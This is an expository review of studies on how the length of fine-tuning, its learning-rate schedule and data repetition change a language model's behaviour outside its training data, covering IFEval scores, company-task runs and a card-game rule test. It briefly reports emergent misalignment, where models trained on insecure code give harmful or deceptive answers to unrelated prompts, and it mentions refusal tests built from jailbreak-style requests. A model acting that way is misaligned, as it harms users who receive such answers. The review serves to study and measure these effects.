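# How the length of fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour outside its training data

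## Steps, epochs and how behaviour far from the training data is measured

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on new data, usually to fit it to one task or style of answering. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes an answer by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers set by earlier training. The model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training it to answer customer-support tickets can also change how well it does arithmetic, whether it keeps to a word limit, or how it answers a question about its own goals.

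Such changes are out of distribution (OOD), meaning that they appear on inputs that differ from the fine-tuning data in rules, task or subject. How much the inputs differ depends on each study's test set. Researchers call it forgetting when a model gets worse at something it could do before fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow, flawed task, such as writing insecure code, gives harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Developers can stop training earlier, so it is useful to know whether longer training makes these effects worse. But "longer" has several meanings, and studies that use different ones can seem to contradict each other when they do not.

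### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the data are prompts with given answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers token by token. For one prompt and answer the training software computes a loss:

loss = − Σ ln p(next token of the given answer | prompt, earlier tokens of the given answer)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the loss is large where the model gave the tokens of the given answer low probabilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that the model is trained here on text that somebody else wrote, while in use it has to continue its own text.

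Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs, called on-policy data. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers per prompt and rewarded those that obeyed an instruction a short program could check, such as a maximum number of sentences.

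Both methods change the weights in the same way. The software takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the batch loss

A step is one update to the model's weights. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and the learning rate scales the size of the update. In most runs, the learning rate rises during a short warmup, then falls towards the end. According to *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025), a high rate lowers the loss quickly at first but later makes the weights overshoot and oscillate, which is why practitioners start high and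 then reduce it.

LoRA is a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used it on nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, where the added matrices amounted to 3.1 to 12.6 percent of the parameters. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

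One can also ask how far the outputs have moved. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's probabilities P and the original model's probabilities Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose the original model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model answers "yes" with probability 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. It would be zero if the two models were identical. Swapping the models in the formula gives 0.51, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both put the models in the same order. The divergence also depends on the prompts, because a fine-tuned model can differ greatly from the original on the trained task and hardly at all on small talk.

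### What "longer" can mean

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned models on 5,400 examples of insecure code at a batch size of 128, so one epoch takes 43 steps. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples of company tasks for up to eight epochs, which takes about 2,500 steps at a batch size of 16. The eight-epoch run has about 58 times as many steps as one epoch on the insecure code, but it processes only about seven times as many examples (40,000 against 5,400), and its dataset has fewer distinct examples.

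The length of fine-tuning involves at least four quantities: the number of updates, the repetition of data, the amount of fresh data and the total movement of the weights. Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates in an epoch without changing the data, and O'Neill and colleagues found that smaller batches reached a lower loss within one epoch for this reason. Extra epochs add both updates and repetition, whereas new examples add updates without repetition. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates, an experimenter has to hold the number of examples processed constant and compare, for example, two passes over 5,000 examples with one pass over 10,000.

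Movement of the weights is harder to read off a training recipe, because it depends on the learning rate and on the gradient at every step, and because successive updates can partly cancel. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, give a bound on the damage that a single step can do. They define forgetting as the rise in loss on separate examples of old tasks, and show that for constants C₁ and C₂

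forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

where η is the learning rate and L the loss on the current batch. When the rate is small the first term dominates. Halving the rate halves it, and so does a fall in the loss from 4 to 1. A few early steps, taken while the new data still surprise the model, can thus disturb old abilities more than many late ones. The proof covers plain gradient descent, and Prashant and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, so it shows what a step could do and leaves open what a typical step does.

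Joshi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, always for two epochs, and varied only the learning rate and the batch size. Compared with a run that used higher values of both, a run with lower values scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on a suite of older abilities. Smaller batches mean more steps per epoch, so the run with more steps forgot less. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how much training has disturbed a model.

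### Checkpoints from one run, or separate runs

Researchers mostly use one of two designs to study the effect of fine-tuning length. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps of a run and tested each one. O'Neill and colleagues trained a new model for each of one, two, four and eight epochs, and each run completed its own warmup and decay. With a decaying learning rate, a checkpoint saved after one epoch of a longer run differs from a model trained for only one epoch.

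The most common schedule, cosine decay, fixes the rate at step t from the planned total length T. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives it as

rate(t) = lowest + ½ · (peak − lowest) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

and calls T a hidden endpoint, since it enters every step. Take a lowest rate of zero and ignore the warmup. One epoch into an eight-epoch run, the rate still stands at 96 percent of its peak, while a run planned for one epoch has by then brought it down to zero. Summed over that epoch, the learning rates of the long run come to about twice those of the short one, with the same examples and the same number of steps. The checkpoint has had bigger updates and no settling phase.

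Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from pretraining, the original training on general text. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared cosine schedules of several lengths and found that, at any given step count, the model whose schedule ended at that step predicted text best. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the gain from the final decay tends to grow as training goes on, so a fixed correction would not close the gap. For fine-tuning, O'Neill and colleagues reran Qwen3-8B with a constant learning rate instead of cosine decay. At the best LoRA rate, the constant schedule was worse in all six settings, by 0.045 nats (units of natural-log loss) on average. At three times that rate, the constant runs ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 nats above that of their own best checkpoint.

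Checkpoints show when in a run a behaviour appears, require only one run, and allow a fair comparison between two models on the same schedule. *ZEMA* (2026), a study of a training algorithm, reports that its mid-run numbers do not match what a completed shorter run would have given, but that the comparison between its two arms at each checkpoint is still valid. Separate runs more closely reflect a developer's choice of how many epochs to plan for, but they provide little information about what happens between two and four epochs.

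The distinction matters for early stopping, which means ending training, or choosing a checkpoint, before the planned last step. Early stopping is the obvious remedy for overtraining, which means continuing to train after the model has almost fully learned the target task. But a model stopped early under cosine decay differs from one trained on a shorter plan, and a threshold such as "step 20" depends partly on the schedule. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way around this, used for a Japanese model series. The developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and added a short decay whenever they wanted a finished model. According to the report, this made checkpoints at different training lengths comparable.

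### Degrees of distance

A test can be close to the training data or very far from it. In the closest tests, the task stays the same and a rule changes. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on instructions such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, then tested it with limits of 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower than models whose training had covered the tested range. A test is a little further from the training data when it uses whole kinds of instruction that were withheld from training.

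Some tests combine a task the model was trained on with a requirement it was not trained on. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses one such test, MathIF, for models fine-tuned on mathematics. The model must solve a problem correctly and also follow an instruction, such as writing only in lowercase letters, and an answer that misses either requirement fails. Other tests are further from the training data and measure a different task, such as general knowledge after training on tool use. Tests of unrelated conversation are the furthest. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, asked models fine-tuned on code to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

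A model's results at one distance from its training data are a poor guide to its results at another. When Pyatkin and colleagues applied RL on checkable instructions to an 8-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on instruction types included in the training and from 25.5 to 44.6 on types that were not. Its score on school mathematics barely changed (84.3 to 83.2), and its score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Whether this run improved the model outside its training data therefore depends on which test is used.

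### The instruments and their faults

Researchers most often measure behaviour far from the training data with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The suite that Joshi and colleagues used covers nine areas, including code, mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. An average score can hide forgetting, because it stays the same if a model loses 100 answers it used to get right and gains 100 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks each question separately and counts those that go from right to wrong.

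That count needs a correction for guessing, since two models that guess at random on two-option questions will show 25 percent "forgetting" with no knowledge to forget. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of chance losses as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, the correction is 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2 percent. If 10 percent of the questions went from right to wrong, 8 percent remain after the correction. The paper's example gives a remainder of about 6 percent, which does not follow from its formula. A model may still have the knowledge even if a loss remains after the correction. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised in code that answer a factual question and then go on to write program code, which makes the answer hard for the scoring software to find.

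*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of general instruction-following. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. No human or model has to judge the answers, but the program makes mistakes. Under strict scoring, a model that ends an email with the right phrase in bold type can fail because of the formatting marks. Loose scoring ignores the marks, but it may also delete the first line of an answer and so pass one that breaks its word limit. Results can be counted by instruction or by prompt. GPT-4 followed 83.6 percent of the individual instructions but satisfied every instruction in only 76.9 percent of the prompts.

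A more serious weakness of IFEval is overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types of checkable instruction for a benchmark named IFBench, and found that leading models of mid-2025 scored below 50 percent on them, while many models passed 80 percent on IFEval. A lower IFEval score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect both a real loss of instruction-following and a loss of practice in its 25 familiar formats. IFEval's instructions are also narrow. *LIFT* (2026) contrasts IFEval with benchmarks such as InFoBench, which breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, including some about content.

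Refusal tests present harmful requests and count how often the model declines. Joshi and colleagues include one test with plain requests and one with requests worded to get past a refusal. These tests measure compliance, which is only part of safety. A model may decline to help with a crime and still propose violence when nobody has asked for it. For this reason, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote their sentence openings to avoid leading towards harm. A model that refuses everything can also have a high refusal rate, and harmful prompts alone will not reveal this.

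Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers often have a second language model score them. Schreiber and Goldstein collected three completions for each of 240 prompts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate them from 0 to 10. In a repeat run on a sample, the judge gave the same score 94 percent of the time. Its agreement with another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a very consistent judge can still apply a standard that another judge does not share. Another problem arises when the judge also shaped the training data. O'Neill and colleagues built their datasets by revising answers until they passed the same evaluation they later used to score the models, so they treat the score as a measure of fit to the task and use IFEval as a cross-check.

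None of these scores shows by itself what caused a change. To isolate the effect of the flawed content, Schreiber and Goldstein trained a control model on secure code in the same way and counted only the difference between the two models as emergent misalignment. This removes the drift that any fine-tuning produces. But if both models get worse at the same pace as training goes on, the difference stays at zero, even though a user of either would notice the decline. Studies of training length therefore also need a comparison with the original model.

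The figure that developers watch most closely during training is validation loss, the prediction error on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. They use it to check whether the model is learning the task or merely memorising its examples. It does not measure OOD behaviour, because it is averaged over task examples only. O'Neill and colleagues compared two eight-epoch runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a decaying rate. The model reached almost the same validation loss in both (0.13 and 0.14), but its accuracy on IFEval was 0.15 in one run and 0.39 in the other. They call this single probe indicative. Held-out examples can be a poor guide even to performance on the trained task. For tool use, Joshi and colleagues decided against validation examples drawn from the training distribution, because these represented the task's own, harder test set so poorly.

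## Company tasks trained for one to eight epochs

A company fine-tuning a model for one task often has a fixed set of examples and has to decide how many passes, or epochs, to make through them. O'Neill and colleagues tested this decision on four tasks from customers of Baseten, where all three authors work. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. In separate runs, they trained the models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs, using a learning rate and batch size that had worked well for that model and task in one-epoch runs.

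The tasks are labelled support, leasing, security and docs. Their prompts are long, from about 5,500 tokens for support to 20,000 for docs, and the answers average 167 tokens for support and about 3,000 for docs. A language model, GPT-5.5, grades the answers by criteria Baseten worked out with each customer. For support, it checks whether the answer follows the customer's instructions, and for leasing, whether it contains a critical error. For security, it compares the findings with the expected ones, and for docs, it grades the markup and the writing.

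### Validation loss, task score and IFEval

In every combination of model, method and task, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose steadily up to the eighth. On the harder tasks it rose by 40 to 120 percent. The 1.7B model overfitted more than the 8B models, with its loss reaching its minimum early and then rising faster. The untuned models' loss was several times the minimum, so this rise undid only part of the improvement.

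The judged task score did not worsen when the loss did. O'Neill and colleagues write in their account of the runs that the score "holds or rises" through eight epochs, but in their summary that it does not improve past about two. They plot the score for each combination and the median across all of them. According to the caption, untuned models score low, fine-tuning raises the score, and the score then holds, which supports a reading between the two descriptions. Some combinations may have gained a little from the later epochs, but scores in general neither rose nor fell.

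The loss formula may explain why validation loss and judged score can disagree. A model that has seen the same 5,000 answers eight times may put nearly all its probability on one wording. If a held-out answer uses a different wording, the loss is large. A token whose probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, for example, adds 4.6 to the sum instead of 2.3. A judge that scores whether the model's answer is acceptable need not give it a lower score for favouring one wording. O'Neill and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that among one-epoch runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, a lower validation loss usually went with a higher judged score. Validation loss was therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a learning rate but a poor one for choosing the number of epochs.

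The training answers had already passed the same evaluation, so the judged score measures only fit to the task. It would stay the same if the model got worse at something the evaluation leaves out. Baseten also has a commercial interest in fine-tuning, and the web page where O'Neill and colleagues published the study in June 2026 advertises the company's training software. This is a reason for some caution about the good task scores, but less of a reason to doubt the damage they report on IFEval, since that result does not help promote long training runs.

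Prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on the support task, where accuracy dropped from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. The 8B models scored 0.78 before fine-tuning.

O'Neill and colleagues write that most of the erosion comes from fine-tuning at all, and that extra epochs only deepen it. Their clearest case, the support task, does not fit this, because only 0.05 of the total fall of 0.44 had happened by two epochs and the other 0.39 came afterwards. The statement fits the extraction tasks better, such as security, where the model pulls specific items out of a document. On these tasks, IFEval was low from the beginning and stayed flat as epochs increased. They call this a low "base" score, but an untuned model has the same IFEval score whichever task it is later trained on, so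 the low figure probably comes from the shortest runs. If so, these models had lost much of their instruction-following within the first epoch or two and had less left to lose, so their flat scores don't show that long training is harmless.

One possible reason for such losses is a change in answer length. When Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on one of their tasks, its average answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. Many IFEval instructions set a minimum number of words or sections, and a model that has learned to answer briefly will fail them even if it interprets them correctly. The support task, with its 167-token answers, could plausibly have the same effect, though O'Neill and colleagues do not report the length of their models' IFEval answers.

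### Repetition, method and learning rate

O'Neill and colleagues trained the two 8B models with LoRA on 10,000 and 15,000 examples of the leasing, docs and security tasks for one, two or four epochs, to separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates.

When the runs processed equal numbers of examples, training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower validation loss than repeating 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percent on average. O'Neill and colleagues report a further gain from moving to 15,000 examples in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9 percent on average. They list these as equal-budget comparisons too, but the budgets differ, because runs on 15,000 examples process 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 in total, while runs on 10,000 process 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000. The 5.9 percent therefore combines the effects of new data and more training.

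The best number of epochs stayed near two whatever the size of the dataset. In all 12 larger-data curves, four epochs gave a higher loss than the best shorter run, and in five of the six model-task pairs, the lowest loss came from two epochs on 15,000 examples. Two epochs on 15,000 examples involve three times as many updates as two epochs on 5,000. The rise in validation loss therefore depends mainly on how many times the model has seen each example, and much less on the number of updates.

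The evidence on instruction-following is weaker. IFEval scores fell from one epoch to four in ten of the twelve combinations of model, task and dataset size, by 0.15 on average. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that more examples and fewer repeats would have preserved instruction-following. But their reported comparison at equal budgets covers only validation loss, and a four-epoch run makes four times as many updates as a one-epoch run on the same data. It is still unclear whether new examples protect instruction-following when the number of updates is equal.

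These scores also come from small samples, with 50 IFEval prompts and 50 task examples for each model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that carry out research tasks, describes an agent that was misled by a sample of this size. The agent was choosing fine-tuning data for a model of 3 billion parameters and tested its choices on 50 samples, which gave a standard error of about 0.07. According to its notes, it followed a false lead for about eight rounds because of a score of 0.52 against 0.48 for the untuned model. When it switched to all 541 prompts, the standard error fell to 0.021, and every LoRA run scored worse than the untuned model. Similarly, the difference between two 50-prompt scores has a standard error of about 0.1, so a fall of 0.15 in one combination could be chance. An average over a dozen combinations is much steadier, so the general direction is probably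 right.

At the same number of epochs, LoRA and full fine-tuning lost similar amounts on IFEval, although LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and so might be expected to preserve more of the model's earlier abilities. On the trained tasks, LoRA did clearly better on leasing and about equally well on support. O'Neill and colleagues infer that the erosion comes from longer training, not from the method. However, each method ran at its own best learning rate, and LoRA's is far higher. The comparison therefore shows what a developer would get from either method with good settings, but not whether LoRA would forget less at a lower rate.

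Two eight-epoch runs of Qwen3-8B on the support task scored 0.15 on IFEval with a constant learning rate and 0.39 with a decaying one, which suggests that the number of epochs is only part of the explanation. The constant rate also gave a lower task score. O'Neill and colleagues do not state whether these runs used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on this task ended with an IFEval score of 0.34 in the main series, so the 0.39 may come from LoRA.

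They interpret the result as a recovery, in which the final phase of small updates restores much of what the earlier phase damaged. Alternatively, the decaying run may never have suffered the extra damage, because its updates were smaller for most of its length. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring IFEval before and after the decay. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because there is only one run of this kind.

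Behaviour outside the training data also seems to depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for one epoch on each task with the standard optimiser, AdamW, and with a newer one called Muon, choosing the learning rate with the lowest validation loss for each. With the same data and number of epochs, the task scores were about level, but the Muon models scored higher on IFEval for all four tasks, by 0.09 on average. That gap is larger than the difference between the untuned 8B score and the two-epoch support score.

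Baseten also tested each model on the other customers' tasks. Averaged over the five combinations of model and method, the longest runs raised the score on the trained task by 0.32 to 0.66 for docs, support and security, but barely changed it for leasing, on which the untuned models already did well. Every average score on an untrained task fell, by 0.05 to 0.44, with the largest losses on leasing. O'Neill and colleagues report these changes only for the longest runs, so it is unclear from the results how much of the damage a single epoch would have done. They repeated the test in the larger-data experiment but set the results aside because timeouts had spoiled several output files.

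### Instruction-following in models trained to reason

Developers also train models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and such models often follow instructions less well. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81 percent on IFEval, while s1-32B, a reasoning model made from it, scored 58 percent. Such a comparison cannot show the effect of training length, because writing out the reasoning can lower the score by itself. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), prompting models to reason step by step, without any training, lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models. Llama3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent.

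Fu and colleagues also found that a model follows instructions less well when RL allows it longer answers. All those runs lasted three epochs, so the result concerns the length of the answers, not the length of training. The closest they come to testing longer training is comparing training stages on MathIF, their own benchmark of 420 problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B followed all the instructions in 15.95 percent of the problems. After SFT on 18,000 worked solutions it did so in 7.86 percent, and after a further stage of RL in 7.62 percent, a difference of one problem. In three other models the added RL changed the result by at most three problems. The extra stage did little further harm, but the models' scores were already low by then, and RL is a different kind of training rather than more SFT.

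Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training length directly in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions for eight epochs, or 640 steps, and measured IFEval scores during training. Qwen3-14B-Base's score had fallen after one epoch, but by the end of the eighth it had recovered and risen above its starting point.

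The recovery depended on the model and the training data. Ren and colleagues ran the same schedule with three other datasets: the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning, short solutions written by people, and reasoning about a number game called Countdown. The table gives IFEval accuracy in percent before training and after eight epochs on each dataset.

| Model | Before | Long reasoning | Solutions without reasoning | Short human solutions | Number game |
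|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.8 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 37.8 | 52.3 |
| InternLM2.5-20B-Base | 51.1 | 46.9 | 52.6 | 39.1 | 39.6 |

Training on solutions without reasoning raised all three models' instruction-following scores, while training on the short human solutions, which were of mixed quality and sometimes skipped steps, lowered them. After training on the long reasoning, InternLM2.5-20B was 4.2 points below its starting score. Eight epochs can therefore improve or damage instruction-following, depending on the training data.

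The difference in starting models probably explains part of the contrast with Baseten's results. Ren and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained and did not yet follow instructions reliably. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 54.8 percent for instruction-following when each instruction was counted separately, which is the more lenient method. Baseten's untuned 8B models scored 78 percent by the stricter method. A model that starts low can pick up some instruction-following from well-organised answers of any kind, whereas one that already follows most instructions has more to lose. Neither study trained both kinds of model on the same data, so this explanation is untested.

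The models' answers in these runs also became much longer early in training and then gradually shorter, and scores tended to be weakest when answers were longest. Fine-tuning can therefore disturb instruction-following by making answers too long as well as too short. With long reasoning, further training removed some of the excess length.

Ren and colleagues also compared repetition with new data, using 640 updates and batches of 32 in both runs. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 63.4 percent on IFEval after eight passes over 2,500 examples and 59.8 percent after one pass over 20,000. Repetition therefore did less harm than new data here, whereas on Baseten's tasks new data gave the lower validation loss. The two results involve different measures and tasks, so they don't conflict, but the IFEval comparison makes it harder to attribute the loss of instruction-following in the Baseten runs to repetition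 itself.

The learning rate affected the results in both studies. Ren and colleagues extended training to 16 epochs. With a decaying rate, most scores held steady or kept improving, but with a constant rate, some scores outside mathematics began to fall late in the run. When they doubled the constant rate, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, and the answers began to grow longer again.

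## A card game with changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tasks such as a card game and tested them with changed rules. A model did better under the changed rules after SFT followed by RL than it had at the end of SFT. The paper's title has become a common summary of how the two training methods differ. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result but also tested the model throughout SFT. The model did better under the changed rules before the halfway point of SFT than at the end.

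In GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards as text and has to write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. In training, J, Q and K all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they count as 11, 12 and 13. With the cards 5, 4, K and 7, the training rule allows (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 = 24. Under the new rule, the same formula gives 30, so the model has to find another, such as (13 − 5) × (7 − 4). Both rules require the same kind of arithmetic. The training prompt gives the face cards' values in a template slot, so the test prompt presumably gives the new values there. If so, the test also measures whether the model follows a stated rule that contradicts its training.

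### Accuracy during supervised fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues trained all the weights of two models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested them on 234 hands of cards. A hand counts as solved if any of up to six attempts is right. At checkpoint 10, Llama broke the required answer format in 80 percent of its attempts and solved no hands under the new rule. By checkpoint 50 it had learned the format and solved 12.4 percent of them. That figure rose to 17.5 percent at checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues attribute this rise to better arithmetic, since the format no longer changed.

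After that, accuracy under the new rule fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising and the loss on held-out hands like those in training kept falling. A developer watching the usual training curves would get no warning of the decline, unlike in the Baseten runs, where validation loss began to rise after about two epochs.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft by part of the same team, reports the size of the decline. Of 234 hands, Llama solved 41 (17.5 percent) at its best checkpoint and 21 (9.0 percent) at the end of SFT, while Qwen fell from 46 (19.7 percent) to 40 (17.1 percent). The standard error of each score is about 2 to 2.5 percentage points, so Llama's fall is unlikely to be chance, but Qwen's could easily be. A further SFT run in the later paper shows a steeper decline, from 38 solved hands at checkpoint 100 to 11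 at checkpoint 1,200, while accuracy under the training rule rose from 25 to 76 percent.

Jin and colleagues do not state how many updates separate consecutive checkpoint numbers, so it is unclear how much training these numbers represent. If the gap is one update, then 1,100 updates of 64 examples each would use about 70,000 of Llama's 100,000 training examples, and the decline would have happened within the first epoch, before training repeated any examples.

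The best checkpoint sometimes came late in training. Jin and colleagues also trained both models on two other tasks. The navigation task used compass directions in training and left and right in the test, and the matrix task asked for the rank in training and the determinant in the test. In these four runs, the best OOD checkpoints were 45 out of 60, 95 out of 100, 50 out of 140 and 650 out of 800. OOD performance had fallen by the end of SFT in all four runs, but three of them had peaked at least three quarters of the way through.

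The loss on new-rule hands was also a poor guide to accuracy. It was lowest at checkpoint 30 (0.43) and had risen to 0.77 by checkpoint 140, when accuracy was highest. Jin and colleagues explain this by separating an answer into two steps, converting the cards to numbers and then writing a formula. They argue that the model increasingly reads K as 10, which makes the correct answer less probable, but its arithmetic also improves, so it writes more correct formulas when it converts the cards correctly. Their error log does not clearly support this, since the share of attempts with wrong numbers fell from 21 percent to 4 percent between the two checkpoints.

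The log ends at checkpoint 150, so it cannot show whether the later decline came from misread cards or from worse arithmetic. A model that keeps treating K as 10 may still do arithmetic as well as before. "Forgetting" is also a loose description, because Llama gained much of this ability during the run.

### Reinforcement learning from different starting points

Jin and colleagues then applied RL to SFT checkpoints between 0 and 1,600, using PPO, an algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the model's probabilities. RL improved Llama's accuracy under the new rule only when it started from a checkpoint between about 420 and 1,200, and it rarely beat the best SFT checkpoint. According to the draft, RL after the full SFT stage raised the number of solved hands from 21 to 36 for Llama and from 40 to 46 for Qwen. The draft gives Llama's recovery as up to 85 percent of the loss,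 but 15 of 20 lost hands is 75 percent.

The recovery reduced accuracy under the training rule somewhat. Jin and colleagues also report that continuing RL beyond their usual day on four processors lowered both accuracies, although much longer RL runs have improved reasoning in other studies.

RL might help partly because many hands have several solutions. For 1, 3, K and 6 under the training rule, both (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) and (10 × 3) − (6 × 1) equal 24. If the training data contain only the first, SFT lowers the probability of the second, although it is equally correct. RL rewards either formula, so it pushes the model less towards copying the exact wording of its examples.

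Jin and colleagues attribute the limited range of useful starting points to the balance of rewards. PPO uses the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than expected from the model. It has few successes to reinforce when nearly all attempts fail, and little contrast between good and bad answers when nearly all succeed. Jin and colleagues estimate that RL works when roughly 40 to 80 percent of attempts earn a positive reward, and they use accuracy under the training rule as a guide to that share.

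They also found that the advantages at the useful checkpoints were more evenly spread and closer to a bell curve. They measured this closeness with KL divergence, which other researchers use for a different purpose: to measure how far a fine-tuned model is from its original and so predict forgetting. The cut-off values come from the same runs they are meant to explain, so this part of the evidence is a correlation.

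A second set of runs, on Qwen, does not fit the 40 to 80 percent range well. These runs used GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the starting points.

| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before RL | Training rule, after RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
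| 300 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 63.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 | 57.3 | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

RL raised accuracy under the new rule from all eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100 and lowered it from the other eight. Many of the changes are only a few hands, but the regular pattern is good evidence that RL helps only from a middle range of checkpoints. The balance of rewards does not predict where that range lies. Between checkpoints 400 and 700, Qwen solved only 32 to 35 percent of hands under the training rule, yet RL still helped. From checkpoint 1,200 on, it solved 61 to 68 percent, well within the range of success rates supposed to suit RL, but RL lowered accuracy under the new rule. Jin and colleagues also suggest that long SFT makes a model's answers less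 varied, which leaves RL fewer alternatives to try. This would fit the upper limit of the checkpoint range better, but they do not test it separately.

### Choosing the best checkpoint with the test itself

The finding that RL rarely beats the best SFT checkpoint depends on how one picks that checkpoint. Jin and colleagues chose the one with the highest score on the OOD test and compared that score with the result of RL. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Between checkpoints 60 and 150, Llama's accuracy under the new rule varied from 13.2 to 17.5 percent and averaged 15.6. After RL it was 15.4 percent, lower than the peak but about the same as the average. It would be fairer to choose the checkpoint on one set of hands and score it on another, or to choose it with one changed rule and test it with a different one.

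The best SFT checkpoint was also much worse at the trained task than the best RL model. At checkpoint 100, Qwen solved about 20 percent of hands under either rule. After RL from checkpoint 800, it solved the same share under the new rule (19.7 percent) but 47.7 percent under the training rule. Checkpoint 800 was the best of 16 starting points, so the RL model's OOD score may also be partly luck, but the difference on the trained task is far too large to be explained by luck. A developer who wants both abilities would prefer the RL model.

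Even so, the comparison is enough to answer Chu and colleagues' claim, because it shows that a model can generalise better in the middle of SFT than at the end. Choosing the best checkpoint in hindsight is reasonable for that purpose. But the comparison does not show that stopping SFT early is a practical substitute for RL, since a developer seldom has the relevant OOD test in advance. The checkpoints also come from a run with a decaying learning rate, so a run planned to end at checkpoint 140 might have scored differently.

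### Mathematics data and general benchmarks

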